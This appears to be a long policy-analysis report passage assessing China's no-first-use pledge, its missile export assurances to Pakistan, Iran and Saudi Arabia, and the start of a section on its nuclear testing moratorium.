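A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors detect an incoming attack but before the first enemy warhead explodes. Chinese military writers call this an "early warning counterstrike". The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, allows such a launch once China has confirmed that nuclear missiles are on their way, and treats it as consistent with no-first-use. But Fu Cong, the former head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said that launching on warning would violate no-first-use and called on every nuclear state to give up the practice. Cheng cites both positions.

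The disagreement is about when a country has "used" a nuclear weapon. If use begins at launch, an enemy that has fired nuclear missiles has already used them, and China would be retaliating even if it launched before they landed. The textbook's reading holds as long as the warning is correct. If the sensors report an attack that is not happening, or if the incoming missiles carry conventional warheads, China would become the first user by mistake.

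In its April 2026 report, the Foreign Ministry promises a counterstrike if China "suffers a nuclear attack". The wording could cover an attack already in flight, although it sounds as if China would wait for an explosion.

#### How much weight the readings deserve

Cheng cites Kulacki's warning that military textbooks do not necessarily reflect the leadership's views, and the China scholar Tong Zhao's doubt that nuclear experts have much influence under Xi. The textbooks are better evidence of what officers can argue without getting into trouble. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired PLA general, wrote in 2018 that those who favored dropping no-first-use were a minority, though they had support among the public and "some PLA members".

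In its most recent China report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the US Department of Defense judged that Beijing "probably increasingly seeks" to use its nuclear forces to discourage or limit outside intervention in a conventional war. The department did not conclude that China had abandoned no-first-use, and noted that Beijing keeps reaffirming the policy. If this judgment is right, Beijing benefits from other countries' doubts about its promise, because nuclear weapons cannot deter a conventional intervention unless the intervening country fears first use. The judgment is tentative, however, and Kristensen and colleagues caution that US officials rarely publish the evidence behind such assessments and can lean towards the worst case.

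### Judging the promise before a war

Outsiders could see China break its no-first-use pledge only if it used nuclear weapons first in a war. Until then, the pledge's meaning is "left to the interpretation of the declarant", according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the new era*.

In peacetime, the only physical evidence of whether a country would keep a no-first-use promise is its nuclear posture: how many weapons it has, what kinds, where it keeps them and how quickly it could fire them. That evidence is useful to the extent that a government planning to keep the promise would build a different force from one planning to break it.

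For most of the promise's history, China's nuclear forces fell far short of what a useful first strike would have required. When Lieggi wrote, after the 2005 episode, China had about 30 intercontinental missiles, kept unfueled in silos with their warheads stored elsewhere. Firing them would have taken preparation, and they could have destroyed at most a fraction of the American arsenal, so a first strike would have invited devastating retaliation for little gain.

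China also chose not to deploy some weapons it could have deployed. It tested a neutron bomb, a type of battlefield nuclear weapon, in 1988 but never fielded it. According to a 2016 Carnegie Endowment essay, Western observers predicted in the 1990s that China would acquire tactical nuclear weapons and perhaps revise no-first-use. China kept the policy, and in 2021 two American specialists still thought it was unlikely to adopt tactical weapons.

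This history is weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears, because a government that cannot afford a first-strike force shows no restraint by lacking one. Lieggi argued that the policy owed less to altruism than to "other limiting factors", mainly money and technology. But she also observed that the arsenal had grown more slowly than the economy, so by the 2000s China could have bought more weapons than it did.

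She also argued that abandoning no-first-use would require a much larger arsenal and a new command system, which China would struggle to hide. China has since built a much larger arsenal.

### How quickly China could fire

China has largely kept its practice of storing warheads apart from missiles during the build-up. Kristensen and colleagues believe that nearly all Chinese warheads remain in storage, many of them in a central complex under the Qinling mountains. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had about 24 warheads mounted on missiles, about 4% of the roughly 600 that the Pentagon counted that year. Kristensen and Korda also wrote the 2024 estimate, so it is not an independent check on their current one.

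Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it. Xi's purge of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, gives him a reason to keep warheads out of its custody.

Before a launch, the force would go through six stages of alert. It begins at day-to-day readiness, then speeds up missile preparations and tightens base security. Crews move to full readiness, and selected base commanders gain authority to launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sets the timing and sends mobile launchers to their firing sites. The last stage is the launch order, which comes from the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi chairs. This structure lets the force hold off arming itself during a crisis. That suits a country expecting to retaliate, but a leader who had decided to strike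 first could order the same steps.

#### The silo fields

Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for an older liquid-fuelled missile. The total of 350 silos is greater than the number of silo-based intercontinental missiles Russia has.

The new missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch. The US Department of Defense says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that his team could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications.

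A loaded silo holds a missile, but the missile may not have a warhead on it. Satellite images may eventually help show whether it does. Builders finished underground complexes at Hami in 2022 and 2023, and tunnelling at Yumen has been under way since early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think these could become warhead stores. Warheads kept a few kilometres from the missiles would still count as separate, but crews could fit them much sooner than warheads stored in distant mountains.

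#### Early warning

China is acquiring the sensors it needs to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense estimate of five early-warning satellites by early 2025. The department reports that these satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the track. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would need to do to empty its silos before an attack arrived.

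In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government confirms part of this in general terms. It says that China is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but does not say whether China would launch before or after an explosion.

A November 2021 exercise shows how hard it is to judge intentions from training. Umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the standard evacuation. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. If a nuclear battalion responded this way to a real conventional strike, its commander would be ordering first use.

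#### Low-yield weapons

The Pentagon's latest report gives its first estimate of the yield China wants for a low-yield warhead, under 10 kilotons, which is less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials said the DF-26 and a missile carried by the H-6N bomber would be suitable for delivering it. Kristensen and colleagues think China may already have a low-yield warhead. China could also adapt an existing design, but a very different one would probably need test explosions.

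Small warheads matter to this dispute out of proportion to their number because they could be used either first or in retaliation. A country losing a conventional war might use one in the hope that its enemy would not reply with a larger attack. China could also use one to answer a small American nuclear strike without destroying a city, and the Pentagon itself describes the purpose as "limited nuclear counterstrikes". Cheng dates Chinese calls for a proportional response to 2018, when the United States announced plans for more low-yield weapons.

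China has also promised never, under any conditions, to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Read literally, this promise would rule out a nuclear strike on an American base in Japan even if the United States had used nuclear weapons first.

### The size of the arsenal against the forecasts

American forecasts of the arsenal have been badly wrong in both directions. Kristensen and colleagues collected most of those below.

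| Forecast made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | More than 800 warheads by 1994 | Still only in the low 200s in 2020 |
| 1999 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s in 2020 |
| 2020 | Pentagon | Double the low 200s within a decade | Low 600s by 2024 |
| 2021 | Pentagon | 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 in mid-2026 |
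| 2022 | Pentagon | About 1,500 by 2035 | The Pentagon has not repeated this forecast |

Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging the growth of China's nuclear forces, and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China "has outpaced every previous estimate". That is true of the 2020 forecast, but the 1984 and 1999 forecasts were far too high.

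Growth in China's warhead stockpile slowed in 2024, according to the Pentagon, which still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider that feasible. In 2023, independent experts put China's stock of separated plutonium for weapons at about 2.9 tonnes, which might support roughly 1,000 warheads. A much larger arsenal would require new plutonium production, and the reactors that could supply it are behind schedule.

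China's current warhead total is uncertain because China has never published a figure. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's number only by adding up to 160 warheads for the new silos to those they assign to the forces they can see. Their estimate of 620 therefore relies partly on the Pentagon being right about warheads that no outsider has observed.

### Two explanations of the build-up

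Some American officials cite the combined changes in China's nuclear forces as evidence that it is moving away from no-first-use. The old force was small and slow to fire, which made first use impractical whatever the leadership wanted. China now has many more missiles, some of which it could launch within minutes, and is probably seeking warheads small enough for battlefield use. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said that he could drive a truck through the no-first-use policy. Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, suggested that the growing missile force gave China a "de facto first-strike capability".

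Beijing's secrecy makes skeptics more suspicious. Its November 2025 white paper was its first comprehensive statement on arms control since researchers found the silo fields in 2021, but Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that it neither acknowledged nor explained the build-up. Beijing alone also decides what counts as the "minimum level" at which it says it keeps its forces. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian repeated that claim when a reporter asked about the loaded silos in December 2025, according to The Edge Singapore.

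Kristensen objected that Kendall's point could be made about any nuclear state. He and his colleagues find "little evidence" that the Chinese government has deviated from no-first-use, and argue that a country committed to retaliation might build much the same force. Such a country needs enough warheads for some to survive an enemy's first strike and get past its missile defences.

The number of warheads China needs is the number it wants to land, divided by the share that would survive an attack and again by the share of survivors that would get past missile defences. Suppose, for illustration, that China wants to land 20. If half its warheads survived and none were intercepted, it would need 40. If a tenth survived and defences stopped half of those, it would need 400. Better American missiles and interceptors could therefore lead China to increase its arsenal tenfold without any change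 in its intentions.

The silos' location also fits this explanation. They are farther inland than nearly all of China's older intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. China would have less reason to consider nuclear retaliation for a conventional attack if conventional weapons could not reach most of its nuclear missiles.

A no-first-use policy can justify almost any arsenal, because Beijing chooses the assumptions used to calculate how many weapons it needs to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues write that no enemy could destroy all the mobile launchers China hides in mountain tunnels, so China could have retaliated with some weapons without building 320 desert silos. They suspect it had several motives for building the silos, including prestige and the wish to be a world-class military power.

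The total number of warheads is also a poor guide to the kind of first use that seems most plausible. China cannot disarm the United States, which has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads. Even the highest Pentagon forecast for China, 1,500 by 2035, is less than half of that. A Chinese leader who broke the no-first-use pledge would more likely fire a few weapons to stop a defeat over Taiwan, and China had enough warheads for that decades ago. A larger arsenal matters because it might persuade him that the United States would hesitate to retaliate. Growth makes a limited first strike less dangerous for China, but it isn't evidence that anyone plans one.

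The build-up has mostly weakened the old evidence for China's no-first-use promise, but it has provided little evidence that China intends to break it. Cheng reached a similar judgement after looking for five signs of a shift away from no-first-use. She found two, more warheads mounted on missiles and higher alert, but both also make sense for a country trying to retaliate faster. She did not find exercises that rehearse first use, a renewed omission of the policy from official statements, or growing support among Chinese writers for dropping it.

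Exercises would be the best way to decide between the two explanations. Tong Zhao writes that Chinese nuclear drills begin with an enemy nuclear strike and have crews work under simulated radioactive contamination. Repeated drills in which crews practised firing nuclear missiles while a war was still conventional would be strong evidence that China was planning for first use, because a force meant only for retaliation has no reason to practise this. But outsiders would need to know the scenario, and the Chinese account of the 2021 exercise left it out.

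How China handles low-yield warheads would be the next best evidence. Silo missiles are at fixed, known positions, so keeping them armed could simply protect them from a surprise attack. China can hide its mobile DF-26s and could wait for a crisis to arm them. If it kept low-yield warheads on them in peacetime, the more likely purpose would be early use in a regional war.

Beijing could also offer evidence in its own favour by basing nuclear DF-26s apart from conventional ones and stating publicly that a conventional attack on its nuclear forces would not release it from the promise. *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU*, from the British disarmament group Salisbury CND, reports that the conference president's draft text of May 2026 reflected the idea of backing no-first-use with changes to the forces themselves.

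## Whether China's missile transfers broke its export assurances

China's missile export assurances are easier to test than its no-first-use pledge because foreign intelligence services could watch what it shipped. Beijing gave the assurances several times between 1991 and 2000, in different words each time. US officials eventually concluded that China had sent complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan after it first promised to follow the MTCR Guidelines. In October 1994 China promised not to export missiles of that class. Washington has published no finding that China delivered complete missiles of that class after that promise, although a press report describes a delivery to Saudi Arabia. Sales of parts, materials and know-how continued, and they are hard to reconcile with the broader promise China made in November 2000.

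### Four promises in nine years

| Date | What China promised | What Washington did | Transfers disputed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To follow the MTCR "guidelines and parameters" | Lifted its June 1991 sanctions in March 1992 | M-11 missiles or parts to Pakistan, November 1992 |
| 4 October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted its August 1993 sanctions on 1 November 1994 | Parts and a missile factory for Pakistan, guidance equipment for Iran |
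| 27 June 1998 | To prevent exports that could help Indian or Pakistani nuclear-capable missiles | Made the same commitment | Continuing help to Pakistan's missile programme |
| 21 November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | Waived sanctions and resumed satellite licensing | Twelve reported shipments of parts to Pakistan in early 2001 |

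In the spring of 1991, American intelligence spotted launch vehicles for the M-11 in Pakistan. In June the Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese state companies. The sanctions stopped exports to China of high-speed computers, missile technology and American satellites due for launch on Chinese rockets.

James Baker, the US secretary of state, went to Beijing that November to settle the dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (September 1996), Baker announced the first assurance on 17 November with no Chinese official beside him. He said the Chinese intended to observe the MTCR guidelines and parameters, and that the Americans understood this to cover the M-11 and the longer-range M-9. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" them. Four days later the ministry said that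 China "intends to abide" by them.

Washington wanted the promise in writing, and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen sent Baker a letter on 1 February 1992. Neither government had published the letter by 1996. On 22 February 1992, the Foreign Ministry said publicly that China would act in accordance with the guidelines and parameters after the United States had lifted its sanctions. No Chinese statement named either missile.

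Pakistan ordered M-11 missiles in 1988 and reportedly paid $83 million towards the contract in late 1992. That December, newspapers reported that US analysts had seen perhaps two dozen of the missiles in Pakistan. The Clinton administration responded in August 1993, but found only that China had shipped M-11 equipment, not missiles. It sanctioned Pakistan's defence ministry and 11 Chinese organisations under the State Council, China's cabinet. China and Pakistan denied that China had transferred any M-11s.

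By the mid-1990s most US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. They relied on intercepted messages, informants and satellite photographs of the crates, but nobody had photographed a missile outside one. US law required harsher sanctions for transferring complete missiles than for transferring parts. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation* (1997), State Department non-proliferation official Robert Einhorn told senators in April 1997 that the government had not decided whether China had transferred complete missiles. He said it was not confident enough to make a decision with such far-reaching consequences.

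Kan reports that the United States concluded only in 2000 that China had sent complete M-11s to Pakistan, and then waived the penalties in return for another Chinese promise. American officials had a diplomatic reason not to reach that conclusion sooner, so the lack of an official finding in the 1990s is weak evidence that China had sent only parts.

American accusations could also be wrong. In 1993 US officials believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yin He*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it and found none. Einhorn maintained that the intelligence was right about what someone had meant to load, but conceded the goods were not aboard.

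### Why the M-11 was over the limit

Press reports in 1991 gave the M-11 a range of about 290 km, and published estimates usually put its warhead at about 800 kg. The MTCR threshold is a range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload, so a Chinese official could argue that the missile fell outside the regime, although it would fly farther with a lighter warhead.

The rocket equation gives a rough idea of how much farther. A rocket's gain in speed equals the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its launch mass divided by its mass after the fuel has burned:

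speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(launch mass ÷ final mass)

Suppose a missile has 2,200 kg of propellant, 800 kg of casing and other hardware, and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second, and that gravity and air resistance reduce its final speed by 300 metres per second. These are round numbers chosen to reproduce the M-11's reported range, and the M-11's true specifications may differ.

With an 800 kg warhead, the missile weighs 3,800 kg at launch and 1,600 kg once its fuel is gone. The motor adds about 1,990 metres per second, but losses reduce the final speed to about 1,690. At the best launch angle, range is roughly the square of the final speed divided by gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared), ignoring the curve of the Earth and the distance covered while the motor burns. That gives about 290 km. With a 500 kg warhead, the masses are 3,500 kg and 1,300 kg,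 the final speed is about 1,980 metres per second, and the range rises to about 400 km.

| Warhead | Approximate range in this example |
|---|---|
| 800 kg | 290 km |
| 770 kg | 300 km |
| 500 kg | 400 km |

In this example, removing just 30 kg from the warhead would extend the missile's range to 300 km. A buyer could do that after delivery without changing the motor.

The 1994 joint statement closed this gap by covering missiles "inherently capable" of reaching the threshold. Under this wording, a missile's range is assessed with a 500 kg load, regardless of the warhead the seller fits or the range it advertises. According to the Congressional Research Service, this made it the official policy of both governments that the MTCR guidelines covered the M-11. The public statements of 1991 and 1992 did not contain the phrase "inherently capable". Even some US officials argued in December 1992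 that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the missiles.

If China delivered complete M-11s in November 1992, it broke its promise as Washington had understood it. China could have argued that the delivery was consistent with its own reading of the promise, but it denied the delivery instead. It could no longer make that argument about any new delivery after October 1994.

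### What Beijing thought it had promised

The 1994 statement settled the question of complete missiles but covered parts only through its general reaffirmation of the MTCR Guidelines, even though Washington had imposed the 1991 and 1993 sanctions over parts and technology.

Gill and Medeiros write that China accepted the regime's original Guidelines of 1987 but not the Annex, the list of controlled items. Chinese officials said they had their own internal list but refused to show it to American negotiators. This let companies sell items such as specialised steel with civilian uses while claiming China was keeping its word.

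The Guidelines include the attached Annex in the controls, so accepting the Guidelines without the Annex makes little sense. China's interpretation is more plausible for the regime's 1993 revision, which extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any range or payload that a buyer intended for weapons of mass destruction. China had promised in February 1992 to observe the "existing" regime, so it could reasonably say that it had not agreed to later additions.

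China argued that much of its missile assistance to Iran was for the 8610, which has a range of about 180 km and falls below the 1987 threshold. Chinese companies reportedly sold Iran gyroscopes, accelerometers, computerised machine tools and test equipment. Some of this assistance could also have been used for longer-range missiles, and Gill and Medeiros cite reports that Chinese firms supplied production equipment for Iran's medium-range Shahab-3. They conclude that the companies sold aggressively "while not technically violating" any Chinese commitment.

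American officials recognised the difference in interpretation. Einhorn told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he had no reason to believe China had exported any of the missiles it had named in 1994, but that China seemed to read its responsibilities under the Guidelines less restrictively than the United States or the regime's members did.

#### Taiwan and the lifting of sanctions

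China made its February 1992 promise expressly conditional on the United States lifting its sanctions, but did not say what would happen if Washington imposed new ones. When Washington did so in August 1993, China threatened to abandon its MTCR commitment, but then negotiated a replacement. Beijing treated the promise more like a trade than a rule that applied whatever the other party did.

In practice, Beijing linked its missile promises to American arms sales to Taiwan, though none of the published promises mentions those sales. President Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992, two months before the disputed M-11 shipment. The timing has led many analysts to suspect retaliation, but Pakistan had ordered the missiles four years earlier, so China might have delivered them anyway. President Clinton hoped for a new missile promise when he met Jiang Zemin in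 Seattle in November 1993, but Jiang criticised the F-16 sale and agreed only to discussions.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, China openly warned in April 2001 that planned arms sales to Taiwan could damage cooperation on non-proliferation. Five months earlier, Beijing had given its broadest missile assurance, which contained no condition about such sales.

Chinese officials see a double standard in the MTCR, which restricts sales of missiles such as the M-11 but not of crewed aircraft, even though a fighter can carry a heavier bomb load and make many trips. The Congressional Research Service noted that Chinese officials had at times disputed that missiles were more destabilising than aircraft. American officials replied that most countries had some defence against aircraft but none against ballistic missiles. The Chinese objection is a serious argument about whether the regime is fair,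 but it does not change what China agreed to.

#### The promises that covered parts

In June 1998, a month after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Clinton and Jiang issued a joint statement on South Asia. They said their policies were to prevent exports of equipment, materials or technology that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles to carry them. Weeks earlier, the UN Security Council had asked all states to prevent similar exports, with China voting in favour. The joint statement explicitly covered parts and know-how, but only for exports to India and Pakistan.

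The November 2000 assurance extended China's earlier pledge to every country and ruled out help "in any way". It kept the threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range for the missiles it covered, and China promised to publish a list of controlled goods. After this, a Chinese official could no longer defend the sale of a guidance unit by saying that it was not a missile, but could still say that the government had "no intention" of helping and that a company had acted without government approval.

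### Transfers of parts before and after 2000

After the 1994 statement, the disputes moved to Pakistan's ability to build its own missiles. In June 1995 the press reported a CIA finding that China had delivered M-11 parts in the previous three months. US intelligence agencies also reportedly agreed that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory near Rawalpindi, but disagreed about whether the factory would build whole M-11s or only major components. China's Foreign Ministry called the factory report "entirely groundless".

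The CIA reportedly found that China had also delivered dozens or perhaps hundreds of missile guidance systems to Iran between mid-1994 and mid-1995. Some may have arrived before the October 1994 statement. The claims came mostly through leaks to American newspapers, and outsiders could not examine the intelligence behind them.

China's conduct after November 2000 is more damaging to its record, because the new wording covered missile parts. In the first months of 2001, a Chinese company reportedly made 12 shipments of components for Pakistan's Shaheen-1 and Shaheen-2 missiles. On 1 September, the State Department sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. Kan writes that the penalties effectively stopped exports of American satellites to China, ten months after Washington had agreed to resume processing them.

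China published the promised missile export regulations on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit between Jiang and President George W. Bush. Their control list followed the MTCR Annex, which Beijing had long declined to accept. Exporters now had to register, apply for licences and obtain guarantees from the final user. The regulations also required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew or should have known that the goods were for a missile covered by the rules.

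The United States and some other members blocked China's 2004 application to join the MTCR because they still objected to Chinese missile exports, according to the Arms Control Association. Admitting China would have given it a formal duty to follow the rules and access to shared information about smuggling, but it would also have rewarded a government whose companies were still supplying Pakistan. US intelligence reported that in the second half of 2003 Chinese organisations had helped Pakistan move towards mass production of short-range solid-fuel missiles.

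### Suppliers since 2004

Over the next two decades, the United States accused Chinese companies, traders and research institutes more often than ministries. The US intelligence report for 2011, which Kan summarises, described the Chinese suppliers to Pakistan's missile programme as "primarily" private. The Obama administration announced sanctions on Chinese suppliers of weapons technology 18 times from 2009 through 2014.

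Li Fangwei, a businessman from the port of Dalian who also uses the name Karl Lee, became the best-known case. American officials accused him of selling Iran missile parts and materials for years through a changing set of front companies. The US Treasury sanctioned his main company in 2006. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged him with evading sanctions, alleging about 165 payments in US dollars, worth $8.5 million in total, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest. No court has tried the charges. Beijing objected to Washington applying US law to Chinese citizens. The main question about Li is whether China supported his sales. According to Kan, a US House committee asked for an intelligence report on China's "support" for them, which assumed that it did.

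In 2023 and 2024 the State Department sanctioned several more Chinese firms over Pakistan's long-range missile programme, listing goods such as glass-fibre fabric and machines for winding rocket motor casings. In September 2024 it also named the state-owned Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machine Building Industry, accusing it of helping Pakistan obtain equipment to test large rocket motors. The department described the goods but did not publish shipping records. Chinese officials replied that the sanctions had no basis in international law, but did not address most of the individual sales.

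The evidence for one transfer is public. In 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, announced that it had sold Pakistan a large optical system for tracking missiles in flight, which engineers use to study test launches. Pakistan's missile programme includes weapons above the 500 kg and 300 km threshold, so the sale is hard to reconcile with China's 2000 promise not to help "in any way". China might answer that the system does not go into a missile, but that defence, reasonable under the 1994 text, is weak under the 2000 text.

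**Saudi Arabia.** In 1987 China secretly sold Saudi Arabia about 36 CSS-2 missiles with a range of at least 2,500 km, for $3 billion or more. The sale broke no assurance, because China had not yet given one. Both governments said China had modified the missiles to carry conventional warheads. In January 2014 *Newsweek* reported that Saudi Arabia had bought a newer Chinese missile, the DF-21, in 2007, and that the CIA had agreed to the sale after checking that the missiles could not carry nuclear warheads.

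Neither China nor the United States has confirmed the sale, but if the report is right, it broke the 1994 promise. The DF-21 is far above the threshold, and the promise made no exception for conventional warheads, sales to American partners or sales that Washington had privately approved. The sale would be the clearest known breach of that text, and the United States would not have wanted to publicise it.

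CNN reported in December 2021 that US agencies believed Saudi Arabia was making its own ballistic missiles with Chinese help. Satellite images supported the claim that a Saudi site was producing solid-fuel rocket motors, but did not show who had supplied the technology. China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries' cooperation broke no international law and did not involve weapons of mass destruction. Whether such help broke China's 2000 assurance depends on the range and payload of the Saudi missile, which are not public.

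The most recent dispute is about Chinese shipments of a propellant ingredient to Iran. Solid-fuel missiles burn a mixture that is mostly ammonium perchlorate, which manufacturers can make from sodium perchlorate. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that two Iranian ships would carry more than 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China, enough to make propellant for about 260 medium-range missiles. In April the US Treasury sanctioned companies and individuals in China and Iran over such purchases. In October CNN, citing European intelligence sources, reported that another 2,000 tonnes had arrived after Iran's war with Israel that June.

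The MTCR Annex lists ammonium perchlorate but does not name sodium perchlorate. UN restrictions on missile supplies to Iran lapsed in October 2023. European governments triggered their return in September 2025, but China says that step was invalid. China's Foreign Ministry told CNN it was not familiar with the shipments and that China applies its export controls consistently.

Chinese law requires a licence even for unlisted goods, including chemicals, if the exporter should know they are for missiles. That requirement remained after new dual-use regulations replaced the missile regulations of 2002 in December 2024. The assurance of November 2000 has no list, and its wording covers a chemical shipped to make fuel for Iranian missiles that exceed the threshold, if the Chinese government can fairly be held responsible for the shipment.

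### State decisions, tolerated sales and weak controls

Whether China broke its word often depends on who decided to sell. A government clearly breaks a promise when it orders a forbidden export. It also fails to keep the promise if it knowingly lets a company make such sales, though proving what it knew is harder. A government that tries to stop a sale and fails has not fully kept its promise, but it has not cheated in the same sense.

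The Saudi sale of 1987 was a state decision, and the M-11 deal almost certainly was too. Its seller was a state arms exporter, the contract included launchers and training, and the value was too high for officials to overlook. Einhorn said that support for Pakistan's missile programme was a conscious policy to strengthen an old friend against India. He also told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that exports of specialised missile components appeared to need central approval. If so, the government probably knew about much of the help to Pakistan in the 1990s, including sales of components.

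Controls were much weaker for ordinary industrial goods. Einhorn cited a nuclear case from 1995, when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan thousands of ring magnets, which are useful for enriching uranium. The order was probably worth less than $70,000, and the export system treated the magnets as general merchandise. Washington accepted that senior Chinese leaders might not have known about the sale. China later told American officials that it had removed the person responsible from his post.

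Reorganisation made the problem worse for a time. Gill and Medeiros report that in 1998 China abolished the committee that coordinated arms exports, and the following year it split up its defence companies. Officials they interviewed were unsure who was responsible for approving sensitive sales. This supports the claim that some exports escaped oversight, though the confusion could also have suited officials who did not want to stop them.

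The best way to tell toleration from weak enforcement is to look at what a government does after a specific warning. Einhorn argued that failing to fix export controls for long enough "would actually become a conscious act of neglect". Li Fangwei's case fits conscious neglect better than ignorance. China's police had the resources to find him, and American officials raised his sales with Beijing for years, published the names of his companies and charged him in court. Meanwhile, he reportedly kept trading under new names.

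China also appears to have tolerated the propellant shipments to Iran. A single cargo of a dual-use chemical might escape notice, but shipments were still being reported in October 2025, nine months after newspapers had named the ships and six months after the US sanctions. China could probably have held up these thousands of tonnes of oxidiser through export licensing. When it began requiring licences for several rare earth metals in April 2025, foreign carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. This suggests only that China was able to stop the sales, and no public evidence shows that anyone in Beijing approved them.

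### Did clearer wording and sanctions make a difference?

The best evidence that China kept its assurances is its record on complete missiles. Syria reportedly paid a deposit for M-9 missiles in 1988, but no public evidence shows that they arrived. China and Iran discussed M-9 and M-11 sales and seemed close to a deal in 1991 and 1992, but China apparently provided only technical help. Gill and Medeiros attribute this mainly to American pressure, noting that Washington sent six senior officials to Beijing over such exports in 1991 alone. After 1994, when China's assurances clearly covered the M-11, even American officials who criticised its other sales said it was keeping that commitment.

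China's anti-ship missile exports followed a similar pattern. In 1988 China privately promised to stop sending Silkworm missiles to Iran, and then helped Iran build its own version. In September 1997 it reportedly promised to stop selling the more advanced C-801 and C-802. The CIA judged the following year that those deliveries had apparently ended. By 1999 American newspapers reported a Chinese contract to improve a different Iranian anti-ship missile. China seems to have stopped selling the models it had named while continuing to help with others.

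However, the buyers' needs were also changing. Pakistan wanted factories as well as finished missiles, and it had less reason to import missiles once it could build its own. A shift from missiles to parts would have made commercial sense even without the 1994 statement. North Korea was also selling complete missiles to Iran and Syria, which reduced the market for Chinese ones. These changes could explain some of the decline in complete missile sales after 1994, but they do less to explain the cancelled sales to Iran a few years earlier, when Iran was still eager to buy.

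The first set of sanctions lasted nine months and the second 14 months. American satellite makers lobbied hard against the second set, and Washington began offering to negotiate an end to it within a week of imposing it. China gave a new promise in return for the removal of penalties over earlier sales three times, the third time in 2000. A seller in that position might reasonably conclude that breaking a promise would lead to a negotiation in which it could offer a new one.

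Einhorn thought that threatening sanctions often worked better than imposing them, because a government already under sanctions has less to lose. After the ring magnet sale, Washington suspended approval of export loans for about three months but did not formally impose sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection. A year later, Einhorn said China appeared to be taking that commitment seriously. Gill and Medeiros likewise judged American pressure most effective on nuclear sales to Iran, where Washington could both threaten China and offer it access to American reactor technology.

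The loss of such rewards may help explain why the November 2000 promise achieved less than its wording suggested. The United States had cut off satellite launches again by September 2001, and that trade never recovered. China published its export regulations in 2002 while those sanctions were in force, which suggests that the approaching summit, or its own wish to join the MTCR, also mattered. But the MTCR's members then rejected its application, which left Beijing with one less reason to spend money and political effort on policing its exporters.

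The missile record therefore supports the pressure view only in part. As that view predicts, China largely stopped exporting complete missiles after a precise promise covered them. The view also predicts a sharp drop in sales of parts after 2000, but the public evidence for one is poor. Those sales continued in a form that was harder to trace and easier to deny, which is closer to what the verification view predicts. The self-restraint view has the least support, because China made nearly every one of these promises under sanctions or the threat of them.

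## Whether China has kept its nuclear testing moratorium

China has almost certainly not conducted a large nuclear test since its moratorium began in July 1996, but whether it has conducted small ones is disputed. In February 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. The United States says China hid the test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint signal at the time of the alleged test. The published data fit a concealed nuclear test, a chemical blast or a small earthquake.

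### From 45 tests to a moratorium

Outsiders know of 45 Chinese nuclear tests between October 1964 and July 1996, about half in the atmosphere and the rest underground. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives totals of 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union. China Daily calls China's total the smallest among the five recognised nuclear powers, although Britain also conducted 45 by the usual count.

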